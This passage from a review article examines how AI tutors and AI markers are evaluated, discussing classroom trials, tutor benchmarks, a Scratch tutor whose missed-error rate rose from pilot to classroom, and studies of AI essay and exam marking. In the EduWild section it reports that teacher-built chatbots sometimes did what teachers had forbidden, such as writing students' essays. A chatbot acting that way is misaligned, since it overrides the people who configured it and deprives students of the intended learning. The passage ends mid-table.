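A trial can also find that feedback helps students finish an exercise without testing whether they learned from it. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, Heickal and Lan followed 215 university students through 17 Python labs in autumn 2025. When a program failed any of the instructor's tests, the student saw which ones. Some students also received a short plain-language hint, and others received a new test case meant to expose the error. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the hints and the new test cases.

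Students who received hints were about 9% more likely to reach a correct program at any given attempt (hazard ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.19). This is a relative increase, so if 40% of attempts would otherwise succeed, about 43% would succeed with hints. Their odds of ever reaching a correct program were 2.3 times as high, so if 90% of students would otherwise finish, about 95% would finish with hints.

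Test cases gave no reliable gain. The hazard ratio was 0.92, which suggests slightly slower progress if anything, and students who received test cases were not significantly more likely to finish. The test cases were also less accurate than the hints, so this result does not show that they are a worse form of feedback. Only 66% of the test cases were valid, whereas another model, GPT-4.1, rated 92.5% of a sample of hints as helpful. Test cases from a better model might help students more than hints do.

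The researchers describe their results as associations because only failed programs triggered feedback. The results also concern only practice. Optional exercises between labs were close to a learning test, since students did them without AI feedback and they partly covered the previous lab's material. The paper does not compare scores on these exercises by type of feedback. That comparison would give some idea of what students had learned, although keener students probably did more of the exercises.

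### Interest, cost and frustration

Students' opinions of a system, such as whether a grader is fair or a hint is useful, are weak evidence of whether they want to keep learning. Researchers who study motivation ask students about it more directly or infer it from what they do.

*Turning Errors into Successes* measured interest in the session with ratings of five statements, such as "This session has been interesting", and interest in the topic with three questions about whether participants wanted to learn more. Both scales were very consistent, meaning that people who rated one item highly tended to rate the others highly. The Socratic tutor clearly raised interest in the 13-minute session, but its effect on interest in the topic, equations, was smaller and not quite significant (0.24 standard deviations, p = 0.055). An evaluator who measures only interest in the session would miss this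 difference.

The researchers measured perceived cost, which is what learners felt the work demanded, by averaging ratings of whether practice was emotionally draining and whether it took too much effort. They measured frustration with a single statement. The two measures correlated at 0.80, so they largely overlap, and the tutor's good results on both should not count as two separate successes.

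Low ratings of cost and frustration are also ambiguous, because a student who copies answers will find practice easy. A system like GPT Base could therefore do well on both. Learning can also involve some discomfort. The learners who gained from wrong mathematics hints, for example, were also more confused. These ratings are therefore useful only alongside a test of learning.

### Persistence

Liu and colleagues measured persistence as the share of problems that people skipped once the assistant was gone, which avoids relying on self-reports. But participants earned the same pay whatever they answered, so some may have skipped to finish sooner. In the reading experiment, the researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip. This is reasonable because nobody could have read the text that quickly, but it counts guessing as giving up. The difference in skipping was significant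 in two experiments but not in the larger fractions experiment, which had the better exclusion method. The evidence that AI help reduces persistence is therefore weaker than the evidence that it lowers scores.

The amount of work that students do is an even less reliable sign. Among students without the AI tutor, those who had to get three answers in a row right in NUMI completed 4.6 more questions on the first exercise than those who could move on freely, because the program required them to keep going. They were also 29 percentage points more likely to reach three in a row, but they scored no higher a week later. In the programming course, a long series of submissions could mean that a student was determined or just stuck.

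### Voluntary use

Voluntary use may be the most practical measure, because a tutor can't help students who don't use it. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the practice site Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. In the second year, when the researchers could examine individual messages, 96% of students tried it at least once, but the median student sent it a message in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Of all messages, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

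Students assigned to the program gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year in mathematics, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Because students used the tutor so little, the trial is better evidence about the effect of offering a tutor than about the effect of using one. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes a similar outcome in two other school districts, where most students didn't use their AI tutor enough for the researchers to find out whether it worked.

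Heavy use is not necessarily a good sign. Students used GPT Base willingly, but mostly to get answers, so evaluators should record what students ask for as well as how often they ask.

The fence experiment could not measure voluntary use, because the Socratic tutor started automatically and the participants were paid to finish. A follow-up could offer learners a second session without pay or course credit and record who comes back. It could also give a later test without help and compare the scores of everyone offered each kind of feedback, whether or not they came back.

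## Language-model tutors from benchmark to classroom

Trials of learning need many students and can take years, so developers usually test a language-model tutor without students first. In a benchmark, the tutor receives a fixed set of student answers or questions, and evaluators score its replies. Such a test is inexpensive, anyone can repeat it on a new model, and it can include mistakes that seldom occur in a single class. Later stages involve adults acting as students, then a supervised lesson, then ordinary use. Error rates can change greatly between stages. One programming tutor overlooked the mistake in 18% of its replies to faulty work when researchers piloted it, and in 67% when children used it a month later.

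### Eight questions about a tutor's reply

An evaluator first has to decide what a good reply is. In *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024) merged the criteria of four earlier studies into eight questions about how a tutor responds to a mistake in mathematics. To test these questions, they cut off 192 tutoring conversations just after a student made a mistake or showed confusion, and had seven language models write the next reply. Four trained raters judged these replies and those of human tutors. The table gives the share of replies that did what the researchers wanted.

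| Dimension | Question | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B | Expert human tutors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | Does the reply recognise the mistake? | 94% | 94% | 76% |
| Mistake location | Does it point to where the mistake is? | 84% | 84% | 63% |
| Revealing of the answer | Does it keep back the final answer? | 53% | 81% | 91% |
| Providing guidance | Does it give a correct and relevant hint or explanation? | 76% | 77% | 67% |
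| Actionability | Is it clear what the student should do next? | 46% | 74% | 76% |
| Coherence | Does it fit what the student has said? | 90% | 92% | 79% |
| Tutor tone | Is it encouraging? | 38% | 16% | 92% |
| Human-likeness | Does it sound natural? | 90% | 91% | 88% |

The scores are out of date because the models are from 2024, but later evaluators have reused the questions. Scoring each question separately is useful because a tutor can do well on one and badly on another. GPT-4, for example, recognised almost every mistake but gave away the answer in 47% of its replies. Averaging the eight scores would hide this, and would also allow a high score for natural-sounding language to offset a missed mistake.

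Every conversation in the benchmark contained a mistake or some confusion, so it can't measure how often a tutor rejects correct work. A low score also doesn't always mean bad teaching. The expert tutors named the mistake less often than GPT-4 did, but some may have preferred to let the student find it. Maurya and colleagues give the example of a tutor who replies only "24 × 10 = ?", which offers no guidance but makes the next step clear. They acknowledge that ratings of single replies don't measure learning.

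### Valid steps that the tutor did not expect

Many problems have several correct solutions, and a tutor should accept all of them. Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* with proofs in propositional logic, where each step derives a new statement from earlier ones by a fixed rule, such as deriving "C" from "if A, then C" and "A". The course used only 15 rules, so a program could list every valid next step. The researchers called a valid step optimal if it brought the proof closer to its conclusion and a valid alternative if it did not. They classed all other steps as incorrect.

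The study used 516 unfinished proofs from the logs of a university course. Seven language models from 2024 and 2025 each proposed and explained a next step for every proof, then judged steps in the role of tutor. They judged the steps three times, with more information each time. The tutor first saw only the expert's next step, then also the rule and the earlier statements behind that step, and finally another tutor's feedback as well. This gave 516 × 7 × 3 = 10,836 judgements.

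All seven models had F1 scores of at least 0.94 on optimal steps. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The models did much worse on the other two kinds of step.

| Model | Valid alternatives rejected | Incorrect steps accepted | Sum of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6% | 28.6% | 67% |
| GPT-o3 | 40.5% | 30.0% | 70% |
| Mistral Large | 26.3% | 54.4% | 81% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 54.7% | 28.3% | 83% |
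| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.8% | 70.5% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.1% | 68.6% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.1% | 6.5% | 98% |

The last column shows how well each model distinguished incorrect steps from valid alternatives. A tutor that approved a share *p* of steps at random would accept *p* of the incorrect steps and reject 1 − *p* of the valid alternatives, so its two error rates would add up to 100%. By this measure GPT-4.1 did best and Llama was barely better than guessing, though Llama's figures come from fewer than 50 cases. Gemini and DeepSeek approved most steps, while Llama rejected most of them.

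The result for optimal steps is less impressive than it looks, because every tutor received the expert's next step and could confirm an optimal step by checking that the two matched. Giving the tutors more information hardly helped with the other steps. The choice of model explained over 95% of the variation in scores, and the amount of information explained less than 1%.

The false-acceptance rates may not apply to real students. Judging by the total of 10,836, each model assessed only its own steps, and a model is probably less likely to reject a mistake it has just made than one made by a student. The researchers also counted a valid statement as an incorrect step if the model cited the wrong rule for it, so some of the false acceptances involved valid statements.

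Other acceptances were plainly misleading. One simulated student started from "if not B, then not N" and derived "if B, then not N", calling it the contrapositive. The tutor praised the student for recognising the contrapositive, which is actually "if N, then B".

*TutorGym* (2025), an older benchmark, found a similar imbalance. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, accepted 81% of correct actions in ten areas of mathematics but flagged only 25% of incorrect ones. None of the four models tested flagged more than half of the incorrect actions.

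### When to stop helping

Pal and colleagues tested whole conversations about mathematics problems, whereas the logic benchmark tested one judgement at a time. A very small language model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, played the student, and a somewhat larger one, Qwen-2.5-7B, played the tutor.

| Tutor | Problems solved | Over-intervention | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human tutors' dialogues (MathDial) | 55% | 67% | 13% |
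| Instructed to ask Socratic questions | 76% | 49% | 39% |
| SocraticLM | 70% | 19% | 55% |
| DICE, threshold version | 79% | 0.2% | 34% |

Among the first three tutors, those that interrupted correct students less often also accepted more wrong answers. Pal and colleagues blame the training data. The people or models that wrote the example replies could usually see the right answer, so intervening always seemed justified, but a tutor in use has only the student's words.

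Their own system, DICE, chooses what to do before it writes anything. The options are to accept the answer or to make one of five interventions, such as correcting the arithmetic or asking for a justification. To find out which interventions were worth making, the researchers had simulated students continue with and without each one, and a language model scored their progress as 0, 0.5 or 1. Then

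intervention value = average progress after the intervention − average progress when the tutor lets the student continue.

Nearly half of the interventions in the training data had a value of zero or less. DICE learned mainly from the useful ones, and the threshold version intervenes only when the combined probability of the five interventions is high enough.

This almost eliminated over-intervention but left a false-acceptance rate of 34%. In a longer test, with three problems of increasing difficulty, DICE accepted no wrong final answers, but without a separate check on answers the false-acceptance rate was 29%. A developer who wants a tutor to interrupt less should therefore add an independent check on what it accepts.

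These figures are useful for comparing designs, but a simulated student can't get discouraged or bored. A needless correction adds only a few turns to the simulation, while Azure, the student who was given one on a correct spiral program, spent 12 minutes changing it. "Solved" means only that the simulated student reached the answer, with no later test of learning.

### Explanations for language learners

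A program can check answers in logic and arithmetic, but the right feedback on a foreign language often depends on the situation. For *L2-Bench*, Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) wrote over 1,000 tasks on teaching English as a second language, including feedback, assessment and activity design. They asked 221 practitioners in 45 countries to review the tasks, and the reviewers rated the tasks' realism at 4.42 out of 5.

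Each task has a list of criteria worth between −10 and +10 points, and

score = sum of the points for all criteria that the reply meets / sum of the positive points.

Of nine models, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall score, 85.5%. On the hard tasks, the large models scored between 69.9% and 73.4%.

A score like this doesn't show whether a reply left something out or said something false. Suppose a task has positive criteria worth 10, 5 and 5 points and a penalty of 5 for a false explanation. A reply that misses one of the smaller criteria scores 15/20, or 75%. A reply that meets all three but gives a false explanation also scores 75%, although it could do more harm. The overall score of 85.5% also covers much more than feedback, so it is not the share of feedback that was correct.

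*Ceci n'est pas une explication* (Knight, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes the feedback part of the benchmark, where good feedback should identify the error, consider whether the language suits the situation, and suggest why the error happened. It should also focus on what matters most, show how to improve, and help learners monitor their own work. A wrong past tense, for example, may mean that the learner doesn't know the verb form, has misunderstood the context or has overlooked agreement with the subject. Each cause needs a different explanation, so a confident guess can reinforce the misunderstanding.

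In preliminary tests of leading models, Knight and colleagues observed five kinds of failure:

- The system corrects every small error, so learners can't tell which ones matter.
- It marks something as incorrect, or supplies a better version, without explaining why.
- It checks grammar but ignores tone, as when a job application is grammatical but too informal.
- It assumes one variety of English or one culture.
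- It is inconsistent, or gives a definite diagnosis when several are possible.

The list doesn't show how often each failure occurred, so it is most useful for deciding what to look for. Learners and even teachers may overlook these failures because the explanations sound helpful. L2-Bench also tests only single replies, but Knight and colleagues point out that many harms develop over several turns.

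### The same tutor with an adult and with children

In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026) followed one tutor from a pilot into lessons. Children in Germany built programs from visual blocks in Scratch while sharing their screen and talking with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts speech and images. The researchers instructed the model to help without revealing the solution, then coded its replies using the eight questions from Maurya and colleagues and four that they added.

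In the November 2025 pilot, a researcher who taught at the school put three typical errors into each of eight tasks and discussed the 24 faulty programs with the tutor, using a studio microphone in a quiet room. No children took part. In December, 23 children aged 9 to 13 worked on the same worksheet for about 45 minutes, up to six at a time in one classroom. The sample sizes, 124 in the pilot and 1,170 in the classroom, are numbers of tutor replies, not of children or their mistakes.

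| The tutor's reply | Pilot | Classroom |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the mistake | 31 | 151 |
| Hinted at it vaguely | 6 | 33 |
| Missed it | 8 | 371 |
| Reported a mistake that did not exist | 6 | 48 |
| Had no mistake to deal with | 73 | 567 |
| Total | 124 | 1,170 |

When there was a mistake to catch, the tutor missed it 18% of the time in the pilot (8 of 45 replies) and 67% of the time in the classroom (371 of 555). As a share of all replies, missed mistakes rose from 6.5% to 31.7%, but those figures include replies where there was no mistake to miss. Among the replies with no mistake to miss, the rate of false alarms hardly changed, from 7.6% (6 of 79) to 7.8% (48 of 615). Jacobs and colleagues report 15.7% and 61.5% for missed mistakes because they include the false alarms in their denominators.

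Some of the 371 replies concern the same mistake. If a child left an error in the program for ten turns, the tutor could miss it ten times. In the pilot, the researcher kept asking about an error until it was fixed, so long runs of misses were less likely. This difference probably exaggerates the increase, but a few children with long runs of misses don't explain it. By the researchers' measure, the tutor missed at least half of the mistakes in 15 of the 23 sessions, and the average across sessions was 55%.

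The same researcher inserted the pilot errors, supervised the lessons and did most of the coding. The paper gives no figure for agreement between coders, but the gap is too large to be explained by small differences in judgement.

Other measures would not have revealed the problem, because a reply can be true and clear while ignoring what is wrong with the program. The share of replies with a central factual error rose only from 15.3% to 17.0%. Nearly all replies were easy to understand in both settings, and the share that made the next step clear rose from 80% to 96%. Yet when one child said that the program did not work at all, for example, the tutor replied, "Wonderful! Now we have programmed the square."

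Only seven of the 23 children reported noticing mistakes or nonsense, and nine trusted the tutor's answers to always be correct, even though the children had watched a video explaining that it could be wrong. Seventeen found its voice friendly and patient. Natural speech makes help accessible to children who read slowly, but it may also make them less likely to question a wrong answer.

### Why the pilot looked better

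The most important difference is probably that the researcher began each pilot conversation by describing the error. The pilot therefore tested whether the tutor could find the cause of an error it had been told about. In class, the tutor often had to detect the error first.

Children also told the tutor much less. Half of their spoken turns had six words or fewer, and the most common was "yes". In one conversation, a child answered "yes" and the tutor confirmed that the blocks were nested correctly, although the screen showed they were not. A human teacher would have looked at the screen, and might also have seen from the child's face that the answer was unreliable.

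The sound was also worse. Children interrupted the tutor 220 times, and the microphones picked up classmates, the teacher and children thinking aloud. Google had also released a new version of the model between the two stages, and the researchers could use only the latest one. They can't tell whether the errors came from the speech, the screen images or something else.

Harder tasks are an unlikely explanation, because the pilot covered all eight tasks, while 98% of the classroom replies concerned the first two. However, children's own programs can contain several errors, whereas each pilot program had one inserted error.

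A few cheap tests could separate these causes. Running the 24 pilot programs on the December version would show the effect of the new model. An evaluator could then repeat the conversations without describing the error, and again with short answers taken from the classroom recordings. Playing classroom noise during the clean conversations would show how much the noise mattered. If misses rose sharply when the adult stopped describing the error, the developer would know that a better microphone would not be enough.

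The pilot was still worth doing. The tutor's errors in the pilot made the researchers doubt whether they should use it with children at all, and they went ahead only with a short session, a warning video and constant supervision by a teacher. Without supervision, the tutor's higher error rate in class could have done more harm.

### Chatbots that teachers build themselves

*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use of chatbots rather than supervised lessons, which last less than an hour. College teachers had set up the chatbots by writing instructions in plain language. The main analysis covers 900 conversations that students and other intended users had with 35 of these chatbots between February 2025 and July 2026. Most of the chatbots ran on Claude models when the researchers exported the data.

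The teachers had usually tested their chatbots before sharing them, but the tests were not much like real use. Across all the chatbots in the dataset, teachers' conversations with their own chatbots lasted a median of 1.3 minutes, compared with 3.2 minutes for the intended users, and teachers replied in about half the time. They presumably knew what the chatbot was supposed to do and what to ask it, much like the adult in the Scratch pilot.

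Liu and colleagues defined 29 kinds of failure and grouped them under facts, workflow, diagnosis and teaching. Because they had each teacher's instructions, they could check whether the chatbot did what the teacher wanted. Six failures occurred in more than 10% of conversations:

- The chatbot skipped a step that the teacher required, such as an opening check-in (53.8%).
- It did not explain at the start what it could do (33.4%).
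- It gave too much information at once (27.1%).
- It asked several questions in one turn, and the student answered at most one (21.1%).
- It did something that the teacher had forbidden, such as writing the student's essay (16.6%).
- It gave incorrect content (10.1%).

Some of the skipped steps may be harmless, since in 28% of the conversations the student left after one exchange, before any closing summary was possible. Still, an evaluator who checked only factual accuracy would have missed most of the failures.

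These percentages are not comparable with those from the Scratch study, partly because they count conversations, and a conversation with four replies has four chances to go wrong. If the replies were independent, an error rate of 2.6% per reply would produce incorrect content in 10% of such conversations. The researchers also divided by all 900 conversations, whether or not the student had made a mistake. Overlooking a student's error was not among the six most common failures, but many of these chatbots mainly gave information or helped with tasks, so they may have had few errors to overlook.

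A popular chatbot can also distort the totals. Chatbots gave away the answer too early in 8.6% of conversations, or about 77. One chatbot accounted for about 61 of these, or roughly 54% of its own 113 conversations. Two chatbots accounted for about 41 of the roughly 51 conversations in which a chatbot kept asking guiding questions when the student needed a direct answer. Correcting a few chatbots would reduce these failures more than changing all 35.

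A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled most of the conversations. Two researchers also labelled 45 conversations, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on final labels. The model's kappa with those labels was 0.85, higher than the researchers' kappa of 0.71 with each other before the discussion. Overall agreement was good, but a failure that affects 5% of conversations would appear in only two or three of the 45, so the test provides little evidence of how accurately the model assigns the rarer labels.

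### A remedy tested with paid students

Liu and colleagues then tried to reduce the six common failures without changing the teachers' instructions. Before a conversation, the chatbot's language model extracts what the teacher wants the student to do and stores it. The chatbot then introduces itself, and every later reply follows six extra instructions, one for each failure. One instruction limits the chatbot to a single question or small task per reply.

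The researchers tested the change on ten chatbots. They paid 200 American college students to play the intended user for at least three minutes. Half of the students, chosen at random, used the original chatbots.

| Failure | Ordinary use | Paid test, original | Paid test, with the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required step | 53.8% | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| Did not explain what it could do | 33.4% | 6.9% | 0.9% |
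| Too much information | 27.1% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Several questions at once | 21.1% | 27.7% | 1.1% |
| Did something forbidden | 16.6% | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| Incorrect content | 10.1% | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| Gave the answer too early | 8.6% | 6.0% | 9.8% |

The average number of the six target failures per conversation fell from 1.41 to 0.49. This is strong evidence that the instructions changed how the chatbots behaved, because the students did not choose which version they used. The benefit may not be the same in ordinary use. In the second row, for instance, the original chatbots failed far less often in the paid test, which left little to improve. (The two settings are not strictly comparable, since the test gives ten chatbots equal weight and the first column counts every conversation.)

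The last row shows a possible side effect. With 100 students in each group, the increase amounts to about four conversations and could be chance. It is still worth testing in a larger study, because the Turkish students who could get answers on request did worse on their exams. The study didn't measure learning or motivation, so it can't show whether shorter replies and fewer questions helped anyone understand the material.

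### Predicting errors at the next stage

Each stage can reveal something that the others can't, and each leaves out conditions that may matter later.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Which kinds of work a model misjudges, when the right answer is known | Vague questions, missing information, noise and students' reactions |
| Pilot with adults | Whether speech, screen sharing and instructions work together | Students who can't describe what is wrong |
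| Supervised lesson | Whether the tutor notices students' own mistakes, and whether students notice the tutor's | Students working alone, and changes over weeks |
| Ordinary use | Which failures are common, and in which chatbots | A known right answer for every case, and usually a control group |

An evaluator can correct for some differences between stages, such as how often students make mistakes. In the Scratch classroom, 47% of replies were to student work that contained a mistake. Multiplying this by the pilot's miss rate of 18% predicts that about 8% of all classroom replies would miss a mistake. The actual figure was nearly 32% because the miss rate had risen, which adjusting for the mix of cases could not have predicted.

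Benchmarks would be more useful if they included realistic student messages. In *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, Shin, Li and colleagues studied 249 real exchanges between students in a C++ course and a chatbot called CodeHelp. Some students supplied their code and error messages, while others gave only a fragment or a general description. Having sufficient information changed the chatbot's ratings only modestly, and by different amounts for different criteria. This suggests that asking students for more detail would improve such a tutor somewhat but not solve most of its problems.

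CodeHelp was worst at diagnosing the student's mistake and best at giving accurate advice and correct next steps. The Scratch tutor was similarly weak at diagnosis, so a benchmark for tutors should report diagnosis separately from the accuracy of the advice.

Shin and colleagues also offer a way to compare stages when different people do the rating. In simplified form, their model is

log-odds that a rater approves = quality of the reply − difficulty of the criterion − strictness of the rater.

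If enough replies have more than one rater, an evaluator can estimate the three parts separately. Stricter raters in the classroom then can't be the only reason approval falls between pilot and classroom.

Developers should also repeat the earlier tests whenever the model changes. The Scratch pilot produced only 124 replies, so repeating it before the lessons would have taken little time. Retesting with children would take longer, but the classroom results show why a good result with an adult is not enough.

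## University marking and whether human review catches mistakes

Marks from software can count towards a degree, so universities usually plan for an academic to check them. In *Using AI with confidence*, the British awarding body NCFE tells assessors who use AI to review every submission in full. Checking works only if the software's marks are good enough to start from and reviewers correct the bad ones.

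### Three models and 761 essays

*AI in University Assessment*, from Cambridge psychologist Deborah Talmi's research project OpRaise, tests AI marking on psychology essays that 125 students at three British universities wrote for exams and coursework between 2022 and 2025. Talmi's team had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 essays from 0 to 100, then compared the results with human examiners' official marks.

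The researchers tried 27 prompts for each model. The prompts varied in how much of the marking criteria they included, whether they described how marks are usually distributed, and whether they asked for a mark directly, criterion by criterion, or after choosing a degree band. The researchers used 153 of the essays to choose the best prompt for each model, then averaged the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models. The final results also include those 153 essays, which may make the figures slightly too favourable.

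| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 133 | 172 | 456 |
| Same degree band as the examiners | 63% | 53% | 35% |
| Average difference in marks | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The report's summary gives agreement on the five degree bands, from a First down to a fail, as 35–65%. Agreement across all 761 essays was about 44%, because most of them came from Manchester Metropolitan.

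The system did equally well at Cambridge and Nottingham when judged by the average difference in marks, but clearly worse at Nottingham when judged by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa at Cambridge was close to what OpRaise would expect between two human markers, so an evaluator who looked only at that result might have approved the system for Cambridge.

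The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reports that the researchers suspect accuracy varied because Cambridge's marks had the narrowest range and Manchester Metropolitan's the widest. A narrow range makes bands easier to match, since a system that gave every essay the most common band would often be right. But a narrow range normally lowers correlations, and Cambridge also had the highest correlation. The type of work may also have mattered, since all the Cambridge essays came from invigilated exams and all the Manchester Metropolitan essays were coursework.

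### Middling marks and the effect of style

All three models gave strong essays lower marks than the examiners did, and weak essays higher marks. On average, the models' marks were several points lower for essays the examiners had given 75, and several points higher for those given 50. Some prompts told the models to avoid this bias, but it persisted even with the best prompts.

Part of the gap would appear with any second marker. Examiners' marks involve some luck, and an essay with a very high mark has usually had good luck, so a second examiner would tend to give it less. If both markers' averages are 60, then

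expected second mark = 60 + *r* × *s* × (first mark − 60),

where *r* is the correlation between the markers and *s* is the spread of the second marker's marks divided by the spread of the first's. Suppose *r* is 0.6 and the first mark is 75. A second examiner with the same spread (*s* = 1) would give 69 on average, and a model with *s* = 0.6 would give about 65. OpRaise found that the models' spread was between 0.47 and 0.82 of the examiners', depending on the model and university. So the models really do bunch their marks, but the raw gap for the best and worst essays overstates this.

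Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) describes another paper, in which AI tools gave higher marks than people on average. The two findings are compatible because human and AI marks in OpRaise agreed best in the upper 50s to low 60s. A bias towards that range would raise the average mark of a weak class and lower that of a strong one.

AI marks tended to be higher for essays that were longer or had a wider vocabulary, more complex sentences or more linking words. These correlations were mostly small, but the same features had almost no relationship with the examiners' marks. To test whether the features cause higher AI marks, an evaluator could rewrite essays in plainer words without changing the argument, then have the models mark both versions.

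The models would have looked much better if they had been tested only for repeatability. When they marked 100 essays repeatedly over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT 84%. The researchers used the least random setting, so results in an ordinary chat window might vary more. The models also agreed with each other more closely than with the examiners, and at least two of the three chose the same band for over 99% of essays. But they shared the bias towards middling marks, so averaging their marks did not remove it.

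### Comments with and without a known author

The models' comments were three to eight times as long as the examiners', which averaged 100 to 200 words. OpRaise showed examples of both to 25 staff and students in nine focus groups. When the comments were the same length, participants had trouble telling which ones a person had written. After they learned the source, they disagreed about which were better. Some preferred longer, more detailed comments, and others said such comments might put them off.

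The researchers did not collect ratings, so they can't tell from the focus groups how much knowing whether a person or AI wrote the comments changed anyone's opinion. An evaluator could measure this by having readers rate the same comments with randomly assigned "human" and "AI" labels. Some students also said they would feel cheated if AI marked their work. More accurate marks would not answer that objection, because it concerns whether a teacher has read the essay.

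### The case for a second check

OpRaise concludes that none of the systems is good enough to set marks, but suggests using them to check human marking. An examiner marks the essay first, the software marks it independently, and a large difference prompts another look. The examiner's mark stands unless a person changes it, so the models' biases do less damage. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for England's exam regulator, Ofqual, also describes quality assurance as a promising use that requires less evidence than using AI as the sole marker.

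If every disagreement between the model and the examiner about the degree band triggered a review, people would have to re-mark 37% of the Cambridge essays and 65% of the Manchester Metropolitan ones. Many of these would be excellent or very weak essays that the examiner had marked correctly. It would be better to compare the model's mark with the mark it usually gives to essays that examiners marked the same. If essays that examiners mark 75 usually get 65 from the model, another 65 is no reason for concern, but a 50 might be.

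OpRaise did not test whether such differences reveal human mistakes. An evaluator could test this by running the system on past essays and checking whether it flags those whose marks a university later corrected more often than other essays.

### Right marks and right comments

*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* measures how many of Claude Opus 4.6's comments were correct. OpRaise included the same model, but its report does not include this figure. Rayed AlGhamdi used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model work with files on a computer, to mark 60 handwritten midterm exams, answered in Arabic and English, from a computer graphics course in Saudi Arabia. The system received a detailed marking scheme and took about 45 minutes.

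AlGhamdi, who taught the course, marked 20 of these papers without seeing the system's marks, then sorted its 400 comments on them into four categories:

- **Accurate diagnosis:** the student lost marks, and the comment correctly explains why.
- **Accurate confirmation:** the student earned full marks, and the comment correctly explains what was right.
- **Partly accurate:** the comment addresses the right point but contains a substantial error.
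- **Inaccurate:** the comment addresses the wrong point or gives a wrong explanation.

Explaining a mistake is harder than confirming a right answer, so the first two categories need separate rates. Comments on answers that had lost marks were accurate 92.8% of the time, compared with 97.8% for answers with full marks. A class that does well will therefore make the system look more accurate, as with the Munich comments.

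| Question type | Kappa for marks | Identical marks | Accurate comments on lost marks | Accurate comments on full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.98 | 99% | 92% | 100% |
| Short written answer | 0.73 | 65% | 93% | 100% |
| Drawing | 0.74 | 55% | 27% | 56% |
| Analysis | 0.67 | 62% | 99% | 100% |
| Evaluation | 0.65 | 59% | 100% | 100% |

The system marked drawings about as well as written answers, as measured by kappa, but only three of its 11 comments on drawings that had lost marks were accurate. The opposite was true of two analysis questions about screen refresh rates, where kappa for the marks was only 0.26 and 0.15 but 28 of the 29 comments on lost marks were accurate. Presumably the system can identify a missing idea correctly but deduct too much or too little for it.

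In other cases the mark itself was plainly wrong. One student circled the right answer to a multiple-choice question, then crossed it out and circled a wrong one, but the system gave credit for the first choice. It also gave credit to five answers that used words such as "smooth" and "rough" without explaining the idea, much as the Illinois grader had given credit for keywords. On one drawing, it read two separate lines as one continuous line and gave a correct answer no marks.

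The high comment rates warrant some caution, because AlGhamdi wrote the exam and marking scheme, marked the papers and judged the comments alone. AlGhamdi also adjusted some categories to match whether the student had lost marks, and the study does not report how many.

*When LLMs Help* (2026) found a similar split between marks and comments in a course on mathematical proofs. The language model's marks differed substantially from the teaching assistants', but the assistants still found its comments useful for work with major errors. Evaluators should therefore count four outcomes: both right, only the mark right, only the comment right, and neither right. Student complaints are least likely to reveal a wrong comment paired with a right mark, because the student has no lost points to dispute.

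### Why the two studies disagree

The system's total marks correlated with AlGhamdi's at 0.97, far above any correlation in OpRaise. They showed no sign of bunching, with a standard deviation of 2.74 compared with 2.79 for AlGhamdi's. On average, the system's marks were 0.68 higher out of 20.

The type of assessment probably explains most of the difference. Each exam total was the sum of 20 small items with a detailed marking scheme, so errors on individual items could partly cancel out. An essay gets one overall mark, and the OpRaise essays came from 87 different assignments. The exam study also compared the system with a single marker, who had written the marking scheme.

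Repeating the test showed the same problem in both studies. When Claude Code marked 15 other exams twice, a week apart, no paper's grade changed, but both sets of marks averaged more than a mark higher than AlGhamdi's. Marks for drawings were less consistent and were identical for only five of the 15.

The exam figures also come after a review that moved the two sets of marks closer together. AlGhamdi compared them and changed 18 item marks, including seven AI marks that had proved wrong and eight human marks raised to match the system's. The system's average was 1.13 marks above the human average before these changes and 0.68 above it afterwards. The eight raised marks may well be fairer, but AlGhamdi knew the system's marks when changing them, so the human standard was no longer independent. An evaluator should report the agreement measured before any such review.

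### Whether teachers correct a wrong score

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers each reviewed one piece of student work with a suggested score of 5 out of 10. The score was always either too harsh, for work that deserved 8, or too lenient, for work that deserved 2. The researchers also randomly labelled the score as coming from a colleague or from an AI system. The teachers had a checklist showing which of the student's five answers were correct.

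The teachers then gave their own grades. The measure was the distance from the fair grade:

gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|.

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully had a gap of 0.

| Suggested score | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
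| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

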